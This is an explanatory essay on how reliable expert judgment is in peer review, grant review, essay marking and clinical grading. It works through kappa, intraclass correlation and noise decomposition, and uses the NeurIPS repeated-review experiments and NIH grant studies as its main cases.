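# Reliability of Expert Judgment in Peer Review, Grading and Clinical Assessment, and Its Lessons for Supervising AI

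## What reliable and accurate judgment mean, and how they are measured

Expert judgment is a trained person's assessment of a question that no instrument or rule can settle alone. Referees decide whether a paper deserves publication, examiners decide what mark an essay deserves, and doctors decide whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. For more than a century, researchers have tested whether experts agree about the same item and, where this can be checked, whether their judgments are right. The results now matter to AI developers too, because they rely on people, some of them experts, to rate what their systems produce.

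Before breeding from certain dogs, owners have an ophthalmologist inspect the angle between the iris and the cornea, and a severe abnormality there counts against breeding. Two ophthalmologists of similar experience examined the same 60 dogs without seeing each other's grades. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, report that on seven of the left eyes one examiner's grade allowed breeding and the other's ruled it out. If each eye has a true grade, one of the two verdicts on each of those seven eyes was wrong, so the pair made at least seven errors in 120 verdicts, whatever the true grades were. On the 53 left eyes where they agreed, both may have been right or both may have made the same mistake.

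Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Accuracy is how close judgments come to the right answer, where someone can establish one. Low reliability rules out high accuracy for the group as a whole, but high reliability does little to show that judgments are accurate. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree on every paper without considering its merit.

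To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a reference standard, meaning an answer to score the judgment against, such as a biopsy result or a later outcome. Often there is none. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that there is no accepted standard for the quality of a grant proposal, which is why so much research on peer review measures agreement instead. They add that editors may deliberately pick reviewers with different expertise, accepting some disagreement as a result. Cortes and Lawrence argue that since any committee will make errors, some variation may even be good, because it can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

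### Bias and noise

When a right answer exists and the judgments are numbers, statisticians can split the error exactly. Bias is the average error, the part that the judges share. Noise is the variability of the errors, and it arises when judgments that ought to be identical differ. The two combine as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman describes this equation as mathematically trivial but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. Squaring the errors also prevents those in opposite directions from canceling. If one student's mark is seven points too high and another's is seven points too low, both errors count, even though their average error is zero.

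An invented example shows where noise comes from. Two examiners mark the same two essays out of 100, then mark them again some weeks later without looking at their earlier marks.

| | Essay 1, first marking | Essay 1, second marking | Essay 2, first marking | Essay 2, second marking | Examiner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 65 | 71 | 49 | 43 | 57 |
| Examiner B | 55 | 49 | 51 | 57 | 53 |

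The four marks for Essay 1 average 60 and the four for Essay 2 average 50. Three sources of noise make individual marks differ from those averages.

- Level noise is the difference between judges in overall severity. A averages 57 and B averages 53, each 2 marks from the joint average of 55, and 2² = 4.
- Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases once severity is out of the way. A is 2 marks lenient, so one would expect 62 from A on Essay 1, but A's two marks average 68. The gap is 6 marks, it is 6 for every pairing of examiner and essay, and 6² = 36.
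- Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's verdict on the same case from one time to another. Every mark lies 3 away from that examiner's own average for that essay, and 3² = 9.

The sum is 49, so the noise is 7 marks. If the right marks were 50 and 40, the examiners were on average 10 marks too generous on each essay. Bias² is then 100 and the mean squared error is 149.

The book *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the resulting formula, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², which for the two examiners is 4 + 45. In their examples from radiation oncology, one oncologist may always draw larger treatment areas than a colleague (level noise), two oncologists may react differently to a particular kind of tumour (pattern noise),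 and the same oncologist may draw a different line when tired than when rested (occasion noise). Combining occasion noise with pattern noise is practical because researchers cannot tell a judge's lasting quirks from the effects of the occasion if each judge sees each case only once.

Real data of this sort come from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores. They attributed a variance of 1.28 to what a paper's reviewers had in common, 0.24 to differences in reviewers' severity, and 1.27 to reviewers' particular opinions of particular papers. Differences in severity, or level noise, made up only about a sixth of all the noise (0.24 of 1.51). Organisers can estimate a reviewer's habitual severity and subtract it, as the NeurIPS chairs did, but they have no such correction for the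 1.27. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but it would also include any error that all the reviewers made, such as overrating papers with long reference lists.

Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but they need it to measure bias. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of friends at a shooting arcade, where teammates share a rifle and fire one shot each. A team whose shots land close together but off the bull's-eye is biased. If the bull's-eye is removed, anyone can still measure how widely the shots scatter, but not how far they are from where they should be. The calculation for the two examiners likewise used the right marks only at the last step.

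### Agreement on categories

Many expert verdicts are categories rather than numbers, such as accept or reject, or ill or well. The simplest measure for these is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Agreement on the dogs' left eyes was 53 out of 60, or 88%.

The trouble is that some agreement comes free. Two coins tossed together match half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, Cohen's kappa:

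kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if their verdicts were unrelated, calculated from how often each judge uses each category. Here are two invented pairs of judges, each pair with 100 cases.

| | Each judge accepts 20 | Each judge accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 10 | 40 |
| Only the first judge accepts | 10 | 10 |
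| Only the second judge accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 70 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

The selective judges each accept 20% of cases and reject 80%. They would both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases by chance and both reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so their chance agreement is 68%. Their actual agreement is 12 points above chance, out of a possible 32, which gives 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. For judges who accept half the cases, chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50%. Their actual agreement is 30 points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

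An applicant accepted by one selective judge has a 50% chance of being accepted by the other (10 of 20). With the judges who accept half of applicants, the chance is 80% (40 of 50). Raw agreement does not show this difference, because most of the selective judges' agreements are rejections.

The effect can be large, as the results for the dogs' eyes show. The examiners agreed in approving 52 left eyes and in failing only one. Chance agreement was 86%, and kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then calculated kappa for a hypothetical table with the same 53 agreements and seven disagreements, but with the agreements split into 27 approvals and 26 failures. Kappa rose to 0.77.

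Critics count such results against kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out their two complaints. The first is that judges may agree that most cases are positive because most cases really are, and kappa treats that skill as luck. The second is that kappa's model of chance assumes judges always guess, which is not how anyone judges. Both complaints are fair, but the low figure for the dogs partly reflected real disagreement. Kowalska and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each verdict and found 94% for "fit to breed" and 22% for "not fit". The examination was meant to find severely affected eyes, and the examiners could hardly agree on which those were. With so few severe verdicts, though, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from just below zero to 0.38.

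Labels such as "good" or "poor" for a kappa are therefore conventions. Several statisticians have published scales, and they do not match. The agreement on left eyes was "slight" by one scale and "poor" by two others. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and no single cut-off could suit both columns of the table above. A reader can work out what an applicant or a patient faces from the four counts, but not from the label alone.

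### Agreement on scores, and the effect of a narrow range

For numerical ratings the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that is due to the items and not to the judges:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

An ICC of 1 means that ratings differ only because items differ. An ICC of 0 means that knowing which item a judge rated does not help predict the rating.

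An ordinary correlation cannot safely replace the ICC because it ignores differences in severity. Suppose one examiner gives three essays 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every student would get 10 points less from the second examiner. The essays contribute a variance of 100 and the examiners' severity contributes 50, so an ICC that counts severity as noise is 100/150, or 0.67. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, warn that a plain correlation considerably overstates agreement between reviewers whose averages or spreads differ. The ICC also has several versions. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes a model with no systematic differences between raters, one in which the raters are a random sample of a larger pool, and one in which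 they are the only raters of interest. Two published ICCs may therefore not be comparable even when the ratings are equally consistent.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used where neither measure fits. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts, so a one-point gap on a ten-point scale can count less than a five-point gap. On simple tables, its value is close to kappa's. For the two invented pairs of judges, alpha is 0.38 and 0.60.

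All these coefficients depend on the items as well as the judges, as the formula for the ICC shows. If examiners whose noise has a standard deviation of 7 marks (a variance of 49) mark essays whose quality has a standard deviation of 14 marks (a variance of 196), the ICC is 196/245, or 0.80. If the same examiners mark essays from a selective school, where the standard deviation of quality is 7, the ICC is 49/98, or 0.50. With a standard deviation of 3.5, it is 0.20. The examiners are no worse, but noise makes up more of the total variance when the essays differ less in quality, an effect statisticians call restricted range.

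Erosheva and colleagues measured this effect in 2,076 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US funder of medical research. Most of the applications had scores from three reviewers. Over the full range of applications, the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34. They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated the ICC using only those at the top or bottom of the ranking. The estimate was zero when they kept less than about the top 70% or less than about the bottom 45%. Part of that drop comes from the method, since they sorted the applications by the same scores they analysed, and sorting by an outside measure of quality would probably have reduced the variance less. But narrowing the range clearly lowers the ICC. They also showed that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard calculation can return exactly zero when the true value is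 above zero. They were responding to an earlier study that found an ICC of zero among 25 applications, all of them funded, which others cited as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

The same thing happens outside peer review. In *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, raters scored the quality of life that goes with increasing degrees of cognitive impairment. The ICC fell as the impairment grew worse because the scores bunched together, not because the raters disagreed more.

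Judges similarly look more reliable when the items they rate vary widely. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine health professionals rated 60 answers to office workers' questions, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot and standard health leaflets. The ICC for the overall score was 0.93. It was lower within each source, because much of the 0.93 came from the experts' ability to tell the three sources apart. The 0.93 is therefore a poor guide to whether experts can rank two answers from the same chatbot.

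### What averaging does to reliability

If one judge is unreliable, an organisation can ask several and average them. The benefit follows from the ICC formula. Averaging k independent judges leaves the item variance alone and divides the noise variance by k. In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the result that now carries both names. If r is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman–Brown formula for the average of k judges is:

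reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the NIH figure of 0.34, the formula gives 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61 with three reviewers, which matches the value Erosheva and colleagues report. Each further reviewer adds less than the one before. Seven reviewers reach 0.78, and it takes eight to pass 0.80 (2.72 / 3.38). Few journals or funders could find eight willing reviewers for every submission.

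The example also shows again how little the labels mean. On one common scale for the ICC, values under 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good. By that scale, the reliability of one NIH reviewer's score is poor and that of the average of three is good, even though the reviewers and their scores are the same. The relevant figure depends on how the decision is made. It is 0.61 for a funder that averages three scores, but a student whose essay is graded by one examiner needs the reliability of a single score.

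The formula holds only if the judges are interchangeable and their errors are independent. Cronbach (1972) remarks in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* that the theory of error behind the formula had always seemed a little too tidy for real data. If k reviewers trained in the same school, or talked before they scored, they do not provide k independent opinions. Averaging their scores does not remove any error they all share.

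### Four ways to test experts

Most of the evidence about expert judgment comes from a handful of research designs, and each suits a different question.

Researchers most often measure reliability by having two experts judge the same item. Two referees read one manuscript, or two pathologists read one slide, and neither sees the other's verdict. If the same expert judges the item again after long enough to have forgotten it, researchers can also estimate occasion noise. Neither method shows whether the verdicts are accurate, except that when two verdicts are opposite, at least one must be wrong.

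A noise audit applies that idea to a whole organisation. The organisers give realistic files to a set of professionals whom the employer treats as interchangeable, such as an insurer's underwriters, and ask each for a precise answer. In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explains that the auditor need not know the correct answer, because if judgments of the same file vary, so do their errors. The weakness is that the files are not live cases. Studying real cases assigned at random avoids this problem. If a court assigns cases this way, each judge receives a similar mix over the years, so lasting differences in average sentence are due to the judges. These differences reveal level noise in decisions with real consequences, but most pattern noise remains hidden because no two judges decide the same case.

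To measure experts' accuracy, researchers need items with a known answer. They can wait for the answer, as when a biopsy shows whether a scan was read correctly, or create it by planting errors in a manuscript. Exam boards use seed items, which are answers with pre-agreed marks, and mix them into an examiner's workload without telling the examiner. These measurements depend on the quality of the standard used. A panel of senior examiners can itself be biased. Some researchers score grant reviewers by how often the work they reviewed is later cited, but others object that citations do not track novelty or rigour.

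The last design compares an expert with a statistical formula, a fixed rule that combines the facts of a case into a prediction. Both predict, for instance, whether a patient will relapse, and the researcher compares their accuracy. The formula has no occasion noise because it always gives the same prediction for the same facts, so the comparison shows whether an expert's knowledge improves accuracy more than the expert's noise reduces it.

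## Papers and grant proposals reviewed twice

The simplest way to test the reliability of judgment is to have the same item judged twice, and the largest trials of this kind come from peer review. A conference that receives thousands of papers can send a random tenth of them to a second committee, as the NeurIPS programme chairs did in 2014 and 2021.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

At NeurIPS, at least three reviewers normally score each paper, an area chair leads their discussion and recommends a decision, and the programme chairs settle the final list. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence randomly selected 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees, each of which reviewed all 170. Both committees reached a decision on 166. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 repeat,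 which used about five times as many papers. This time each copy of a paper had its own area chair, the two area chairs reported to different senior colleagues, and the organisers told neither committee that a second copy existed. Authors knew about both copies and were instructed to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
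| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The overall rate of disagreement in 2014 should have surprised few people. Before the results came out, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median entry on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The stir came from the overlap in accepted papers, calculated from the same table. The committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with only 22 in common, so a second run of the review would have replaced about half the programme. This estimate was rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of the programme that would survive a rerun between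 38% and 64%. The larger experiment gave nearly the same answer with less uncertainty.

Kappa for 2021 follows from the table. The committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, or 23.4% and 22.1%. Two committees deciding independently at those rates would both accept 0.234 × 0.221 = 5.2% of papers and both reject 0.766 × 0.779 = 59.7%, so they would agree on 64.9%. The real committees agreed on 77.0%. Kappa is therefore (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.345, roughly a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.33.

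The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that the table counts as agreements because their authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves these papers out and finds that the committees split on 203 of the remaining 764, or 26.6%. Kappa then falls to 0.31. Both committees would presumably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers had they stayed in, so the true disagreement rate probably lies between the two percentages.

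Authors may also have caused some splits by favouring one copy of their paper. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented on that copy alone. This could turn a near-agreement into a split. But only two of those 50 papers got into the conference, so commenting on one copy alone can explain very few of the 203 splits. Milder favouritism may have added some.

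Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the respondent think the other committee had been right. The rate of splits drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if a weak acceptance is counted as consistent with a rejection, and a weak rejection as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. So a fair part of the noise concerns papers that could go either way. Other splits involved a specific issue, such as an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that only one committee had noticed. On 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other was unanimous for rejection.

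Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its worth. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed on the order about a third of the time.

### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

NeurIPS selects a few of its accepted papers as "orals" or "spotlights", and the rest are presented only as posters. In the 2021 experiment, one committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with three in common. If both had chosen at random from the 882 papers, they would have had about one in common (29 × 25 / 882 = 0.8).

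Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened at other levels of selectivity from the area chairs' notes on which decisions were close. The last column shows the percentage by which the committees disagreed less often than expected by chance. This percentage equals kappa when both committees accept the same share of papers.

| Papers the conference takes | Share accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects | Improvement on chance |
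|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the best rejected papers | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

A committee's average score for a paper depends partly on the paper's quality and partly on luck in which reviewers read it. When the acceptance threshold is low, many papers score far enough above it that slightly worse luck with a second committee wouldn't get them rejected. Few papers are good enough to pass a very high threshold on merit alone. Most that pass also had lucky reviewer assignments, so a second committee will tend to score them lower.

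The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each committee simply accepts its highest scorers. By a rough calculation, two committees with that correlation, each accepting the top 22.7%, would share 51% of their lists. The real committees shared 49%. If each accepted only the top 3.1%, they would share about a quarter. The real committees shared only a ninth of their orals and spotlights, but that was three papers, too few for the difference to be reliable. Area chairs chose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, and people may well disagree more about that than about quality.

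The chairs concluded that accepting fewer papers would make NeurIPS decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more would leave them about as arbitrary as they are now, relative to chance. People who treat an oral presentation at such a conference as a mark of distinction are relying on the committees' least reproducible decision.

### How much of a score belongs to the paper

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence wrote every review score of 2014 as a sum:

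score = quality of the paper + reviewer's offset + subjective part

The variances given earlier are 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's offset and 1.27 for the subjective part. The offset is level noise, and the subjective part contains pattern noise and occasion noise. The model can separate the parts because different reviewers' scores for the same paper are correlated only through the paper's quality, while one reviewer's scores for different papers are correlated only through that reviewer's offset.

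After the chairs subtract the offsets, quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 of the variance, which is why people often say that half of a NeurIPS score is subjective. In the experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence call consistent with the model's 0.50.

The comparison is invalid because 0.50 is the reliability of one reviewer, and each committee averaged at least three. Averaging three scores cuts the subjective variance to 1.27 / 3 = 0.42, so the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so it is about three standard errors below the prediction. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.55 between averages of three scores implies a reliability of 0.29 for one reviewer. Huang does the same calculation for the 2021 correlation and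 gets 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

The same gap appears in the decisions. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and scores that were half subjective, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers the first had accepted. They attribute the difference from the observed 50% to the small sample, and perhaps to what the simulation left out. That was reasonable in 2021, but later results showed that the rate was almost the same in the second experiment, which had five times as many papers.

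Discussion might explain why the model's estimate is too high. Reviewers of a paper read one another's reviews and talk before they finalize their scores. If this brings their scores closer together, the added agreement is attributed to the paper's quality in the model, even though another committee might have agreed on different scores. To reconcile the two results, about 0.94 of the 1.28 would have to come from the paper and the other 0.34 from the committee, since 0.94 / 1.70 = 0.55.

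The evidence for this is mixed. In 2021 the correlation between committees was 0.575 on the initial scores and 0.586 on the final ones. Agreement between committees was therefore already low before any discussion, and discussion hardly changed it. Discussion can explain only high agreement inside a committee. Reviewers do converge. Huang cites a study of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% after authors had replied.

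*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the variance of a paper's scores within a committee and across both committees. For 298 of the papers reviewed twice in 2021, it was 1.07 within a committee and 1.33 when both committees were pooled. Discussion could explain the difference, but the way the sample was selected would produce a gap even if reviewers never spoke to each other. The sample consists of papers that the conference accepted, and a paper got in if either committee wanted it. As a result, two-thirds of the 298 were split decisions, against 23% of all the papers in the experiment, and papers on which committees disagree will show a gap between committees. The dates matter too, because Cortes and Lawrence described their model in a blog post dated 2 August 2014, two days before the authors' replies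 began. If the published variances rest on the scores of that date, later discussion cannot have inflated them.

Discussion is plausibly part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that it is all of it. For an author who wonders how another set of reviewers would have scored the paper, the relevant reliability of a single reviewer is about 0.3, because the 0.5 figure measures agreement among people on the same committee.

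### What each reviewer notices

Scores do not show whether two reviewers who mark a paper down found the same fault. Liu and colleagues wanted to design a shared checklist for reviewers, so they used a language model to split the 2,319 reviews of those 298 papers into separate claims and match those that made the same point.

A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight across the two committees, together raised an average of 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues appeared in only one review. That so many appeared only once suggests that more reviewers would find more issues. Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species live in a forest from the number seen on only one or two visits. Applied to reviews, it gives an estimate of about 90 issues that this pool of reviewers would eventually raise for a typical paper. One reviewer raises about 6% of that estimated total, and a committee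 of three or four raises about 18%.

The two committees mostly raised different points. Of the reviewers' claims, 34% also came up in the other committee at some level of detail, and 12% came up in practically the same form. General judgments, such as that the techniques look incremental, recurred more often than specific complaints. Counting claims may overstate how much the committees disagreed, because it gives a missing citation the same weight as a broken proof. Two reviewers could reject a paper for the same reason but each list ten different quibbles.

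Many criticisms also appeared to be wrong. For 101 papers, the language model compared the reviewers' claims with the text, and it could call a claim refuted only by quoting a passage that contradicted it. It refuted 18.2% of the concrete claims, meaning those that the paper itself could settle. On a small test with known answers, the model was right 48 times out of 50. However, it used the final published versions of the papers, not the versions the reviewers had read. One reviewer complained that a paper did not mention an earlier study, and the published version discusses that study, possibly because of the complaint. Nearly nine in ten of the refuted claims said that something was missing, which is the sort of fault that authors fix before publication. The real rate of mistaken criticism could therefore be well below 18%.

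One result is less exposed to this problem. Criticisms that both committees made were refuted about as often as criticisms that only one made. Area chairs were nevertheless more likely to mention an issue when more reviewers had raised it. Their written decisions mentioned 6% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27% of those raised by two and 57% of those raised by three or more. Within these groups, it made no clear difference whether the text supported the criticism. An area chair who relies on agreement in this way will filter out some noise but pass on any mistake that reviewers tend to share.

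### Whether growth has made review noisier

The two experiments showed no sign that review changed between 2014 and 2021, although NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers in the second year. Many machine-learning researchers still believe that review has deteriorated as conferences have grown. Two experiments are weak evidence about a trend, and the second is now five years old.

Huang, an independent researcher, used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to estimate, without an experiment, how often two committees would disagree about the same paper. One statistical model estimated how much of the variance in each year's scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers. A second model related average scores to acceptance. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper, drawing their scores from the first model and converting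 them into decisions with the second. With the number of reviewers that ICLR actually used, the simulated committees reached different decisions on 20 to 25% of papers.

Over the nine years the rate rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is not statistically significant. With the committee size held at two reviewers throughout, the rise is 0.62 points a year and is significant. But about two-thirds of this rise comes from withdrawals. By 2025 a quarter of authors were withdrawing their papers, mostly those with low scores, and the calculation excludes these papers. The remaining papers are closer to the borderline, so committees disagree on more of them even if reviewers are no noisier than before. When the withdrawn papers are included, the rise is 0.21 points a year and not significant.

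This is weak reassurance. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted splits on 21.9% of papers for committees of four, while the real committees had split on 26.6% of the papers they decided. Some randomness in the area chairs' decisions, which the method leaves out, would be enough to explain the difference. A bigger concern is that the result still agreed with the experiment when Huang deliberately made the simulated reviewers about twice as noisy. If the method gives acceptable results with much worse reviewers, it could easily miss a gradual decline. ICLR also changed its rating scale three times in the period. No robust trend has appeared so far, but only another experiment could settle the question.

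### Journals

Journal reviewers also agree only weakly, which suggests that the problem is not limited to machine learning, with its enormous conferences and hurried reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of agreement between reviewers, published between 1966 and 2008 and covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), and the mean kappa was 0.17. The ICC is close to the value of about 0.3 that the NeurIPS experiments imply for one reviewer. The kappa is much lower than the 0.345 from NeurIPS, but it measures agreement between individual referees, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between committees that pooled several opinions before deciding.

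The true values are probably lower still. Small studies reported higher agreement than large ones, with expected reliability falling from 0.40 at 100 manuscripts to 0.34 at 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies get published only if they find reasonably high agreement, while large ones get published regardless. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported higher agreement, and these two features together accounted for most of the variation between studies. The academic field made no detectable difference, which counts against the common idea that natural scientists agree about quality and social scientists do not. Hiding authors' names from referees also made no detectable difference, but only three of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from journals known to do this.

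*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982) reports the most famous journal experiment, which was small. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci chose twelve published articles by authors at prestigious American departments, one from each of twelve well-regarded journals. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones and sent each article back to the journal that had printed it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals reviewed the other nine as new work and rejected eight, often citing serious methodological flaws. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication.

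Peters and Ceci's experiment cannot separate random disagreement among referees from a shared bias towards prestigious authors, though people often cite it as proof of one or the other. It changed the referees and the affiliations together, at journals that let referees see who had written a paper, and it had only nine papers and no comparison group. The journals turned down about 80% of submissions, so if their decisions had nothing to do with merit, we would expect them to reject about seven of the nine. If a second review kept half the papers, as at NeurIPS, we would expect four or five rejections, and eight or more only about once in fifty tries. There were thus more rejections than noise at the NeurIPS level would predict. Prestige may explain the difference, but so may the journals' greater selectivity, or the fact that the findings were no longer new after two years.

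### Grant proposals

In the first large replication of grant review, *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers rate 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, half of them funded and half declined. If the new ratings had decided the outcome, about a quarter of the decisions would have been reversed, compared with half if a coin toss had decided. They found no sign that the foundation had picked a biased set of reviewers. Eligible scientists disagreed with one another, so an applicant's success depended heavily on which of them the foundation happened to ask.

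Later studies of NIH review found less agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher and colleagues (2019) used ratings by 412 scientists of 48 proposals for the agency's standard research grant. Each scientist read three proposals, so each proposal had about 26 reviewers, compared with a handful in actual NIH review. Agreement was so low that they estimated it would take about a dozen reviewers to reach even moderate reliability.

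In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the whole NIH review procedure, with 43 experienced reviewers in four panels evaluating 25 real applications. Reviewers' initial ratings of the same application agreed no better than their ratings of different ones. Reviewers also disagreed about what a rating meant, since a given number of strengths and weaknesses in the written critique did not correspond to any particular score.

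Erosheva and colleagues objected that this finding of zero agreement reflects a restricted range, because nearly all the proposals in these studies were good. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 of Pier's applications, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. The ICC for one reviewer was 0.34 in the agency's own records, which include the weak applications. The results from Cole and his colleagues are also consistent with this objection, since half of the proposals they used had failed and agreement was well above chance.

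The objection refutes the claim that grant review is worthless. Reviewers can tell a poor application from a good one, though they had almost no chance to show it in Pier's study. But a funder also needs a panel's help choosing among good applications. If it can pay for only one application in five, the hard decisions are all among the good ones, and Erosheva and colleagues themselves found that reviewers agreed little about those.

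Their own figures allow a rough estimate of how often two panels would fund the same applications. The average score of three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.61. If two panels of three each rated every application and funded their top fifth, they would agree on about half of the winners, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. This is similar to the NeurIPS result, and it comes from data that the critics of the zero finding regard as sound.

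### What panel discussion does

Funders and conferences rely on discussion to resolve disagreements between reviewers. Pier's four panels provide a test of this, because each discussed the same applications. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, but agreement between panels stayed near zero. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), an earlier paper on the same meetings, reports that the panels' scores differed more after discussion than before.

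The title is an example of how this happens. A panel member points out that a colleague's comments do not match the score they gave, and the colleague changes the score. Through such exchanges, different panels develop different ideas of what deserves a 2 or a 4.

The objection about good proposals has less force here. Both kinds of agreement concerned the same 25 applications, so a narrow range of quality cannot by itself explain why agreement rose within panels but not between them. Even if the applications were almost equally good, discussion led each panel to a ranking, and the panels' rankings did not match. Four panels are few, and the estimate of agreement between them is imprecise. But the pattern recurs in other studies. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) concluded, in the words of their title, that "panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant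 proposals", and at NeurIPS in 2021 the correlation between committees changed by only 0.011 from the initial scores to the final ones.

On this evidence, discussion does not make the outcome depend less on which panel an applicant gets. Panel members agree by the end, and they may easily take this as a sign that they have found the right answer. Discussion may still be useful in other ways. For example, it can bring out a fatal error that only one member has spotted, though measures of agreement would not capture this benefit.

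### Reviewers chosen to differ

Some scholars reject the premise that reviewers ought to agree. Bornmann and colleagues quote two of them. John Bailar held that too much agreement shows that the editor has chosen reviewers badly, because reviewers who always agree are redundant. Liv Langfeldt argued that low agreement may indicate a competent panel, since it can mean that the members represent many legitimate views of good research. Cortes and Lawrence point out that conference reviewers have to judge novelty as well as rigour, and warn against trying to remove the subjective element.

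The reviews partly support this. If only one in five issues appears in both reports, an editor learns much more from reading both than from reading either one alone.

But the argument concerns reviewers on the same panel. If an editor forms two panels, each with a statistician and a clinician, the members of each panel should differ from one another, but the two panels should reach much the same decision because they contain the same mix of views. The experiments found nearly the reverse. Pier's panels agreed internally after discussion but disagreed with each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for a paper and divided them at random between its two copies. Both committees therefore had the same brief, yet half of the papers in each one's programme were missing from the other's.

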